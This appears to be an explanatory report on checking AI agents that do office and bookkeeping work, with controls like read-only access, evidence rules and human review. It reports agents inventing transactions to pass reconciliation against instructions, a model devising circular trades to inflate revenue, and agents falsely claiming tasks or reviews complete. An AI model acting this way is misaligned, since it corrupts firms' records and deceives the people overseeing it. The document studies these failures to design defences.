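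Automatic checks on office agents can make the same mistakes. If a firm's checker accepts only one date format, it will report correct entries in other formats as errors, and staff may learn to ignore its reports. Checks on database fields did best in the audit. One of the five benchmarks, WorkArena, tests whether the agent has put the right values into ServiceNow records, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among its 24 failures. By the rule of three, its rate of wrong verdicts could still be as high as about 12%.

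The audit covered only runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures, so it can't show how often they pass an incorrect run. Passing an incorrect run is the more dangerous mistake for an office, because nobody rechecks a result that has passed.

Checking only the final result can also hide how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models, tested against human judgements, to decide whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method and 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't prove that the original passes too many runs. But scoring the subgoals shows whether an agent failed by typing the wrong text or by clicking in the wrong place, which need different fixes.

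### The price of a finished task

Failed runs cost money too. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task and completed roughly one task in five, so each completed task cost about $350. Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark, has since reported that its own agent cost $15.70 a task and completed 28.25% of tasks, which works out to about $56 per completed task.

Neither price includes checking which tasks the agent completed. The benchmark does this automatically, using checkpoints that people wrote for each task. In an office, somebody would have to check every result, and some of the seven in ten that are incomplete will look finished.

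## Language-model agents that closed a company's books

Bookkeeping is easier to check than most office work, because the cash in a firm's accounts should agree with its bank statement at the end of each month. In principle, an agent could keep correcting its entries until the two agree, without anyone having to read them. In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, tried something close to this in an experiment called AccountingBench. The agents kept passing the reconciliation checks while their books became less and less accurate.

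### A year of one company's accounts

Penrose used a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Each month an agent had to close the books, which means recording and categorising the month's transactions, reconciling the accounts and settling the final balances. Penrose compared the results with balances calculated by a certified public accountant (CPA). After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the CPA's figures, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

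Members of the team explained the set-up in a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, which the website frontpage has copied. The agents could search the ledger (the firm's full record of transactions, sorted by account) and the source data, and write their own Python programs. The team gave them a description of the company, its list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions as a guide. Each month began with a fresh session, in which the agent could look up its past decisions and comments.

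The check compared each account's ledger balance with the closing balance on the outside statement. Small differences were acceptable if they came from pending transactions, such as weekly payouts from the card processor Stripe. The agent had to identify the transactions that made up the difference.

Claude and Grok 4 did about as well as the CPA for the first few months. The published chart makes the models look better than they typically were, because the team ran each one three times and showed only the run with the best final accuracy. However, these models were from mid-2025, and newer ones are much better at office work.

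The team had a commercial interest in the subject. One member wrote in the thread about a system that "we" had built at Ramp, a company whose software handles firms' expenses and supplier bills. Such a vendor gains from attention to the problem, but it is not obvious that it gains from showing that agents fail at it.

### How the errors built up

Some of the errors were ordinary. For example, Claude recorded a hosting bill as a software subscription, though hosting is part of the cost of providing the company's service. The bank reconciliation couldn't reveal this because the same amount left the bank either way.

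Wrong balances did more damage. In one case, the ledger's opening balance for a bank account differed from the bank's figure by more than $100,000. A team member said the models tended to ignore such differences, or to make a first pass through the month without removing duplicates. The month then ended with more wrong balances, which became the next month's opening balances. The first month went well partly because its opening balances were clean.

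The team ruled out long sessions as the only cause, since the agent started afresh each month. But the ledger carried over, so an agent starting on April would see March's wrong entries beside the correct ones, with nothing to distinguish them. The agent also had instructions to follow the patterns of past months, so it could treat a wrong entry as a precedent.

### Entries made up to pass the check

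Penrose reported that agents passed the reconciliation without understanding the accounts, either by inventing transactions or by pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. One agent, confused by plus and minus signs, wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference."

The team had explicitly told the models not to game the check. This helped at first, but the models eventually ignored the instruction.

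Penrose claimed that a human accountant would never behave like this. Commenters disagreed, and one wrote that bookkeepers very commonly create transactions to reconcile the books. Accountants call such an entry a plug. The difference is that a manager can ask a bookkeeper about a plug and hold that person responsible for it. Another reader noticed that a few models gave up instead of breaking the rules, and said he would rather have those models do the work. That makes sense, because a firm can see that a month is unfinished, while a plug hides the problem.

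### Why the check lost its value

Suppose that the ledger shows cash of $L$, the bank statement shows $B$, and the check passes if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. If the agent can add an entry of amount $e$ to the ledger, the condition becomes

$$|L + e - B| \le \tau$$

The entry $e = B - L$ always satisfies this, whatever caused the difference. The agent can see both balances, so it knows the exact amount, and it can post the entry because it has write access to the ledger. The reason it gives for the entry only has to sound plausible, since the check covers only amounts. Writing a false explanation in one line is much less work than finding the true one, which may take hours of reading.

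A matching robot in the same position leaves the item unmatched, because it has no rule for doing anything else. A rule could make a robot hide differences, as a generous tolerance does, but an auditor can find that rule by reading the script. An agent can come up with its own way to hide differences during the run, even though its instructions forbid it.

This changes what a manager can learn from a passed check. Suppose that 30% of months contain an error that affects cash, that an honest comparison leaves a visible gap in 90% of those months, and that months without errors always pass. The chance that a month which passed contains an error is then

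$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7} \approx 4\%$$

Now suppose that the agent closes nine in ten of those gaps with a false entry. The share of bad months that pass rises from 10% to 91%, and the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.91}{0.3 \times 0.91 + 0.7} \approx 28\%$$

Before the check, the manager already knew that 30% of months were wrong, so the pass has told the manager almost nothing.

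### A false fee of $400

Suppose customer A pays a $400 invoice by cheque on 30 March. The firm records the payment that day, but the bank doesn't credit it until 2 April, so on 31 March the ledger shows $400 more than the bank. The agent should list the cheque as a deposit in transit. Instead, it posts a $400 bank fee, which makes the balances agree, and March passes reconciliation.

In April both records gain another $5,000 from ordinary business. The bank also credits the cheque, so the bank shows $400 more than the ledger. The agent finds a $400 deposit with no April entry in the ledger. Customer B happens to owe $400 on another invoice, so the agent records the deposit as B's payment, and April passes too.

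| | Correct books | Agent's books |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement, 31 March | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cash in the ledger, 31 March | $20,400 | $20,000 |
| Bank fees for March | $0 | $400 |
| Bank statement, 30 April | $25,400 | $25,400 |
| Cash in the ledger, 30 April | $25,400 | $25,400 |
| Owed by customer B, 30 April | $400 | $0 |

At the end of March, only the incorrect books agree with the bank. By the end of April both versions do, so comparing cash balances will never reveal the two errors that remain in the incorrect books. The year's profit is $400 too low, and B's invoice is no longer open, so the firm won't remind B to pay. If B pays anyway in June, another $400 will arrive with no open invoice to match it, and the agent will need a third false entry.

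Comparing the records line by line would catch the first false entry, because a real bank fee appears on the bank statement and this one doesn't. But it wouldn't catch the second, because the $400 deposit is real and only the customer's name is wrong. Somebody has to look at the cheque to find that error.

### Entries that never touch the bank

Many accounting entries have no matching line on the bank statement. Lightbody (2025), a programmer's blog post on accounting, explains that a firm with $50,000 in the bank and three overdue bills of $25,000 is in trouble, although its bank balance looks healthy. Most sizeable firms therefore use accrual accounting, which records a cost when the firm owes it and revenue when the firm earns it. Under this method, reconciling the bank balance does not check all the work.

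*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent misled by a successful reconciliation. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers for a client's case. The firm expected to recover the money, so under its own policy the payment should have been recorded as an asset, but somebody had recorded it as an expense. The agent, which ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, had to reconcile the firm's list of advances to clients with the matching ledger account. Both stood at $0.00, so the agent reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no adjustment.

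This agent didn't invent anything, but the payment was missing from both sides of the comparison, and the agent took the matching totals as evidence that nothing was wrong. It had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document with instructions for treating them. It met 11 of the 24 grading criteria, partly by showing that the totals agreed.

### Newer models on accounting tasks

*APEX-Accounting* contains 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. Each of the nine models attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on every attempt. On 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct answer.

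These figures understate how well agents do ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose companies whose tasks three strong models had already failed. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, published by the software vendor DualEntry, reports scores of more than 90% on structured tasks and 50% to 62% on complex workflows. Mercor and Ramp, which built *APEX-Accounting*, also have an interest in the result, since Mercor supplies training data to AI developers and the paper recommends more accounting-specific training. Each company in *APEX-Accounting* is frozen at one month-end, so the benchmark can't show whether newer models still carry errors from month to month, as the models in AccountingBench did.

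By contrast, *Can your agent balance these books?* (Thrift, 2026) records one run in which an agent turned a bank statement into finished books and reached the correct closing balance of $2,958.50. Thrift had worked out the answer beforehand, which is a good way to test an agent, but the statement had only three lines and the test came from a vendor of bookkeeping tools.

### What happens when the model sees the gap

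Tumpati and colleagues isolated the effect of showing a model where its balance sheet disagrees with its own journal entries. They gave models bundles of accounting documents and asked for the journal entries and a balance sheet. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, which the model was supposed to report instead of producing a balance sheet. In one version of the test, software calculated the balance sheet from the model's own entries, showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed, and let it revise once.

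This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets for ordinary bundles by 30 to 33 percentage points in three models. But the rate at which the same models reported contradictions fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tumpati and colleagues think the list of differences pushed the models to make the numbers agree instead of questioning the documents, as they should have.

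The test had only 23 contradictory bundles, so these falls are 3, 4 and 12 bundles, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. All three models are also fairly small. Still, the fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 is large, and it fits what happened in AccountingBench. Showing an agent the gap may improve its arithmetic but also lead it to give fewer warnings.

Office users have seen similar behaviour. The CAS Cache, a newsletter for accountants, describes a small business whose bookkeeping agent couldn't match payments to invoices, so it created new transactions in an account called "Ask My Accountant". An accountant can at least find the entries under a label like that, but the owner couldn't afford the clean-up.

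An agent can also make a company's books misleading with real transactions. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, six agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell to one another in a loop to inflate revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part, so whether a trade went ahead depended on which model was the other party. A bank reconciliation would not expose such a scheme, because the company's books would match its bank records.

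### Taking away write access

Accountants have long dealt with people who adjust the books to make them balance, usually by barring whoever reconciles an account from posting to it. This keeps the two records independent, as read-only access does for a reconciliation robot. Under the same rule, an agent can only list unmatched items and suggest an entry for each, and somebody else decides whether to post them. In the example, the ledger would have stayed at $20,400 on 31 March, with one open item of $400.

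The agent could still give a false reason for an open item. If an employee had stolen customer A's cheque, the agent might label the cheque a deposit on its way to the bank, because that is the most common explanation. Software can check that every such deposit appears on the next statement within a few days and, if one does not, return it to the list of open items under its original date.

### Evidence for every adjustment

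An adjusting entry corrects or completes the books at the end of a period. Firms normally require a document for each one, and software can reject an entry without one. It can also compare the amount, date and name on the document with those in the entry. For a bank fee, the document is the line on the bank's statement, so the software would reject the false $400 fee immediately. It would also reject the payment from customer B if it compared the name on the cheque with the name in the entry.

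An agent needs more than instructions to cite its evidence carefully. When Tumpati and colleagues gave one model stronger instructions about citations, the share of otherwise correct entries that cited the wrong documents fell by only 1.4 percentage points. When they showed the model only the relevant documents, it fell by 26.4 points. In an office, software could get part of this benefit by offering the agent only documents from the right supplier and month.

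A genuine document can also fail to justify an entry. In one *APEX-Accounting* task, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use, treating a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. A firm can prevent this by listing the kinds of document that authorise each kind of entry. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation task that requires the agent to state what evidence is still needed to support an adjustment and to leave the original files unchanged.

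### Separate review, before the month is locked

The last of the accountant's usual remedies is to have a second person review the adjustments. A firm may have thousands of ordinary entries a month, which software can match to bank lines, and only a few dozen adjustments. At six minutes each, reviewing 40 adjustments takes four hours. The reviewer should start with entries that the agent posted after a failed check and that exactly equal the gap. A correct entry would also equal the gap, so a match doesn't prove that an entry is false. Entries in vague accounts, such as bank fees or miscellaneous costs, should come next. Circular trades need a different kind of review, because each sale has its own documents and looks wrong only beside the others.

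Accountants can review the software's work and still save time. Public Accountant cites a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants using AI-enabled bookkeeping tools closed the month 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. Accountants stayed in charge of the books in this study, which was not the case in AccountingBench.

The reviewer should also be a person, or at least a different model working from the original documents. The OpenStax textbook chapter *Describe Fraud in Financial Statements and Sarbanes-Oxley Act Requirements* describes a multibillion-dollar fraud that required a whole accounting department to collude. An agent that enters, adjusts and reconciles transactions could falsify the books alone. A second agent running on the same model may accept a false entry for the same reason the first one made it.

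After the review, the firm can lock the month so that later work doesn't change it. The accounting program hledger does this with balance assertions, as hledger's *Checking for errors* explains. The user records the expected balance of an account on a given date, and the program stops with an error whenever the entries no longer add up to it. A firm could also refuse to let an agent start a new month until the opening balances agree with the outside statements and all questions about the old month are settled. In AccountingBench, this would have stopped the agent at the opening balance that was $100,000 out. But a lock also protects wrong balances. If the firm locked March before anyone had reviewed the $400 fee, the program would accept the wrong cash balance of $20,000 every time it ran.

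## Handing cases back to people in language-model workflows

In AccountingBench, a few models gave up on a month they couldn't reconcile, while others invented entries and carried on. A firm can leave fewer of these choices to the model by using it only for single steps in a fixed workflow. Weber describes how vendors of RPA and other automation platforms have added such steps to their products. These workflows typically run unattended, though people may inspect the results on every run, or only when a decision is critical or the model's confidence is low. Nobody inspects the work outside these checks, so where a firm places them determines which errors people can catch.

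### People in 6,003 workflow templates

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined how designers place people in workflows on n8n, an open-source automation platform. Users build workflows by connecting blocks called nodes. One node might read an email, the next pass it to a language model, and a third send a reply. The researchers collected 6,003 templates that use a language model from n8n's public library. The model's main task was most often writing text (31%), extracting information (18%) or planning and carrying out steps as an agent (17%).

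A program followed the connections up to six nodes ahead of each language model to check whether the model's output could reach a node that acts on an outside service, for example by sending an email or updating a database.

| What stands between the model and the outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has to approve | 167 | 2.8% |
| Software that parses, checks or routes the output | 2,509 | 41.8% |
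| Neither | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| The program found no outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| The program could not trace the model's output | 372 | 6.2% |

In 4,268 templates the model's output can reach an outside service, and only 3.9% of these require a person's approval. That share may be too high, because a template counted as requiring approval if even one of its paths did. But the program counted only explicit signs of approval, so it could miss other ways of leaving the decision to a person. For example, one template sorts Gmail messages and saves suggested replies as drafts, which a person can then choose to send, but it has no approval node.

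The second row covers very different levels of protection. A node that only converts the model's answer to another format counts the same as one that rejects a wrong amount.

The templates are also public examples, and firms' own workflows may have more or fewer approvals. Not every outside action needs approval, and the study does not distinguish workflows that need it, such as one that pays suppliers, from those that don't, such as one that posts a daily summary in a team's chat.

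### Which errors the templates handle

Tang and colleagues studied designs without running them, so they could not count failures. They describe the failures to expect, including output in the wrong format, missing fields and wrong content. For example, an invoice workflow might write an incomplete amount into a database.

Only 1,829 templates (30%) use any of n8n's error settings, and 684 (11%) have one placed where it could handle a fault in the model's output. The most common settings let the workflow continue after an error, retry the node, or pass something on even when the normal data is missing. Of the 5,383 uses of these settings, 111 stop the workflow with an error and 100 start a separate workflow for errors.

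These settings take effect only when a node fails. If a language model returns a correctly formatted 7,000.00 for an invoice of 1,000.00, n8n detects no failure and passes the wrong amount to the next node.

Two templates have a fuller design. In the first, a model improves a submitted text, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer for approval in Slack or by email. If the reviewer approves, the workflow publishes the text, and if the reviewer does not answer in time, it sends the request to a manager. The time limit serves the same purpose as an age limit on an exception queue.

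The second template tracks invoices. Staff upload an invoice to Slack, OCR software reads it, and a Claude model picks out the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. In unclear cases, the workflow sends the invoice to a person, who marks it as paid or unpaid, or archives it. But the code doesn't compare the model's answer with the original invoice, so an amount the model misread can pass every check.

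### How an agent gets past a missing number

Suppose invoice 40817, for 1,200.00, arrives without a purchase order (PO) number. Infor's robot has no rule for finding the number, so it puts the invoice under Needs Verification. A computer-use agent told to enter the invoice can look for the number. It might search the supplier's open orders, find one for 1,250.00, and use that order's PO number.

If the agent finds the right order, it saves a clerk several minutes. If it finds the wrong one, the accounting system still accepts the entry, because the order exists and belongs to the supplier. The firm may then refuse a later invoice for that order because the order already looks billed. In both cases the agent reports that it has entered the invoice, and nothing reaches the exception queue.

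An obstacle that would make a robot raise an exception every time may lead an agent to raise one, find a good solution or guess wrong, so the firm shouldn't rely on the agent to decide when a person needs to review the case.

### How often agents claim success falsely

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested how agents handle obstacles. They set 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempted every task once on the normal site and once with an obstacle, such as a temporary error, a decoy record, or a "Saved" message when the server had saved nothing. A competent user could notice each obstacle and get around it. The researchers scored each attempt by checking the data on the server and ignored what the agent claimed.

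They tested six agents that read the page as text. When there were obstacles, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. False success messages caused the most trouble, and 70% of those runs failed. In one, the agent submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged confirmation, and stopped without checking the order's status.

These rates are far higher than a firm should expect on ordinary pages, because the researchers put an obstacle in every task. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have appeared since. But the results give a reason not to treat an agent's willingness to stop as a sign of care. Four of the six agents declared almost every run finished, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about 65% of runs. Even so, 55% of the runs that Opus 4.7 declared finished had failed, as had 58% of those that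 Sonnet 4.6 declared finished.

Newer models also overstate their work when nothing prevents them from completing it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review folders of documents or code. The 12 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and every folder was small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file.

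The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In 52.8% the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 27.5% it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Reviewing files resembles office tasks such as going through a month's supplier statements, though it is not data entry.

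Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents had to change flights, process returns or solve telephone problems. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures, or about one in ten of all conversations.

Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks involved false claims. The simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed the problem before the conversation ended. Advani warns that one set of tasks with 15 false claims can't establish the cause.

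### Thirty-six types of exception

If agents don't report their own exceptions reliably, a firm needs to know what to look for. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception in agents' work. It sorts the exceptions by where the fault lies, such as the agent's goal, its memory or the screen, and by whether the fault arises while the agent is planning or acting. The table applies five of the types to invoices.

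| Type of exception | When it arises | Example with an invoice | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | Planning | The instruction is to pay "the open invoice", but there are three | Require an invoice number in every request |
| Invented fact | Either | The agent makes up a missing PO number | Look for the number in the document |
| Click on the wrong element | Acting | The agent selects the next supplier in the list | Compare the tax number in the saved record with the invoice |
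| Screen not ready | Acting | The agent reads a half-loaded list of open orders | Compare the number of orders with the system's own count |
| Stopping too early | Either | The agent enters three of five invoice lines | Compare the saved total with the invoice total |

The examples and checks here are illustrations, not taken from *SHIELDA*. They suggest that software can detect many of these exceptions without access to the agent's reasoning, because the faults leave traces in the records. The list comes from a literature review, so a firm can't use it to predict which types will be most common in its own work.

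Zhou and colleagues also designed software that handles exceptions while an agent is working. It classifies the exception and picks a prepared response, which may correct the step, change the order of the work or return to an earlier state. In their one case study, it helped a coding agent called AutoPR recover from an error caused by faulty reasoning. They did not measure how often the software works or test it on office tasks.

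### Putting the trigger outside the agent

Suppose the agent can read the accounting system but has no permission to save anything. To enter an invoice, it has to call a fixed tool, which is ordinary code that takes the scanned document and the agent's proposed values. The tool works through the same steps every time:

1. It checks that the PO number appears in the text of the document.
2. It checks that the order belongs to the supplier and that enough of it remains unbilled.
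3. It searches for an earlier entry with the same supplier and invoice number.
4. If the amount exceeds a limit, it waits for a person's approval.
5. It saves the entry, reads the stored record back from the accounting system and compares it with the document.
6. It marks the invoice "done".

If any check fails, the tool sends the invoice to the exception queue. In the example, the PO number the agent found isn't in the document, so the invoice stops at the first step. The clerk sees the agent's suggested order and can confirm or reject it, which is quicker than searching from scratch.

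It is essential that the agent lacks permission to use the normal entry form. Otherwise, it might respond to an error from the tool by typing the invoice in by hand, which would be a reasonable way to complete its task but would bypass every check. If the agent never calls the tool, the invoice stays open and appears as a gap between the daily counts of invoices received and finished.

If an agent misreads a 12,000.00 invoice as 1,200.00, a rule requiring approval above 5,000.00 will not apply. The tool should therefore apply the limit to the larger of the invoice amount and the order amount. An agent could also split a large payment into several small ones, so the limit should cover each supplier's daily total as well as single payments.

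Reading the saved record back would have caught the forged confirmations in the website experiment, and Yin and colleagues suggest it as the most promising remedy for agents that read pages as text. The tool should get the record from the database or a separate report, since the page that showed the false message may also show false data. The tool should also check that nothing else has changed. In 18% of those agents' failures, the agent made all the required changes but usually also altered data it should have left alone.

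The read-back must include where the work ended up. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that changed a program, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the person who asked for them never got them. Similarly, an invoice could be entered with every value right but in the wrong company's books.

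A firm might instead ask a second language model to read the agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five models with several kinds of instructions and scored how well each separated false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to believe confident closing messages. Newer models may do better, but they would still be reading the agent's account instead of the record.

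People may be misled in the same way, as Citibank's approvers were by one another's emails. An approval request should therefore show the original document, the proposed entry and the rule that triggered the request, and leave out the agent's assurance that everything is correct.

### What COSO asks of human review

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), two of whose authors had also written the committee's RPA paper, advises firms to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence and to make human review proportionate to the risk. People who can change the system's settings should not review its output.

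One of its examples is an agent that reconciles accounts. The agent may post an entry only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Other entries go to a queue with enough context for a person to decide on them. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample is checked afterwards.

The policy rules in this example are outside the agent, but the confidence score may come from the model itself, and COSO warns that such models can be confidently wrong. The score is useful only if the firm has tested how reliable it is, for example by having a clerk check a random sample of matches scored above the threshold.

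The guidance also distinguishes two practices that a firm might call human review. In one, a manager approves an entry after looking only at the AI's output. In the other, a person repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and records the result. COSO says the firm is relying on the AI only in the first case, where it asks for stronger evidence about the AI.

It also recommends that staff periodically redo automated reconciliations by hand, which the committee's RPA paper did not recommend. Each firm still chooses its own threshold and sample size.

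### The cost of asking a person

A review is worth its cost if the loss it prevents is larger. Suppose the agent gets a share $p$ of invoices wrong, a reviewer catches a share $r$ of those errors, an uncaught error costs $L$, and a review costs $c$. The firm should review an invoice if

$$p \cdot r \cdot L > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad L > \frac{c}{p \cdot r}$$

A six-minute review at $30 an hour costs $3. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, reviews pay off when an error would cost more than $187.50. If the agent's error rate is 0.2%, the threshold rises to $1,875. The approval limit should be higher if the firm usually recovers wrong payments. If it gets back 90% of the money, an agent with a 2% error rate needs review only for invoices above $1,875.

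The number of approvals also affects $r$, because a reviewer with hundreds of requests a day will probably only glance at each. If the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 40%, the break-even loss doubles to $375. Sending many small invoices for approval can therefore worsen the review of large ones.

Firms can also choose which cases to review by how suspicious they look. Advani trained a simple program to recognise false successes from the words in a conversation. The table applies the program's results to 10,000 conversations, about 700 of which would be false successes at the benchmark's rate. The calculation assumes that each review takes six minutes and that the reviewer recognises every false success.

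| Share sent to a person | Reviews | False successes found | False successes missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 360 | 340 | 50 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 hours |
| 20% | 2,000 | 620 | 80 | 200 hours |

Raising the share of cases sent to a person from 5% to 10% takes about 20 minutes of review for each additional error found, and raising it from 10% to 20% takes about 50 minutes per additional error. At 20%, more than two thirds of the cases the reviewer sees are false alarms. The best language model that Advani tested as a judge found only 13% of the false successes when it could send 10% of conversations to a person.

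The simple program did much worse when it moved from airline to retail conversations or the reverse, and it needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind to recover. A firm would first have to collect such examples from its own checked cases. Comparing saved records with source documents needs no such training and should produce fewer false alarms, so it makes sense to use that comparison first and the program only for work that leaves no record to compare.

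Little published evidence shows how often agents in real offices hand cases to people or how long the reviews take. The studies by Tang, Yin, Smyth and Advani cover templates and tests, not firms at work. Firms that followed COSO's recommendation to track the size of the exception queue and the time staff take to clear it would have these figures.

People also get difficult cases wrong. Yin and colleagues had people attempt 140 of their website tasks. With obstacles in place, they completed 66.4% on the first attempt and 75.0% on an immediate second attempt, compared with 76.4% on a first attempt without obstacles. They probably knew the websites less well than a clerk knows an accounting system. Still, when a clerk finishes an invoice that the agent could not, the entry should go through the same tool and checks as the agent's entries.
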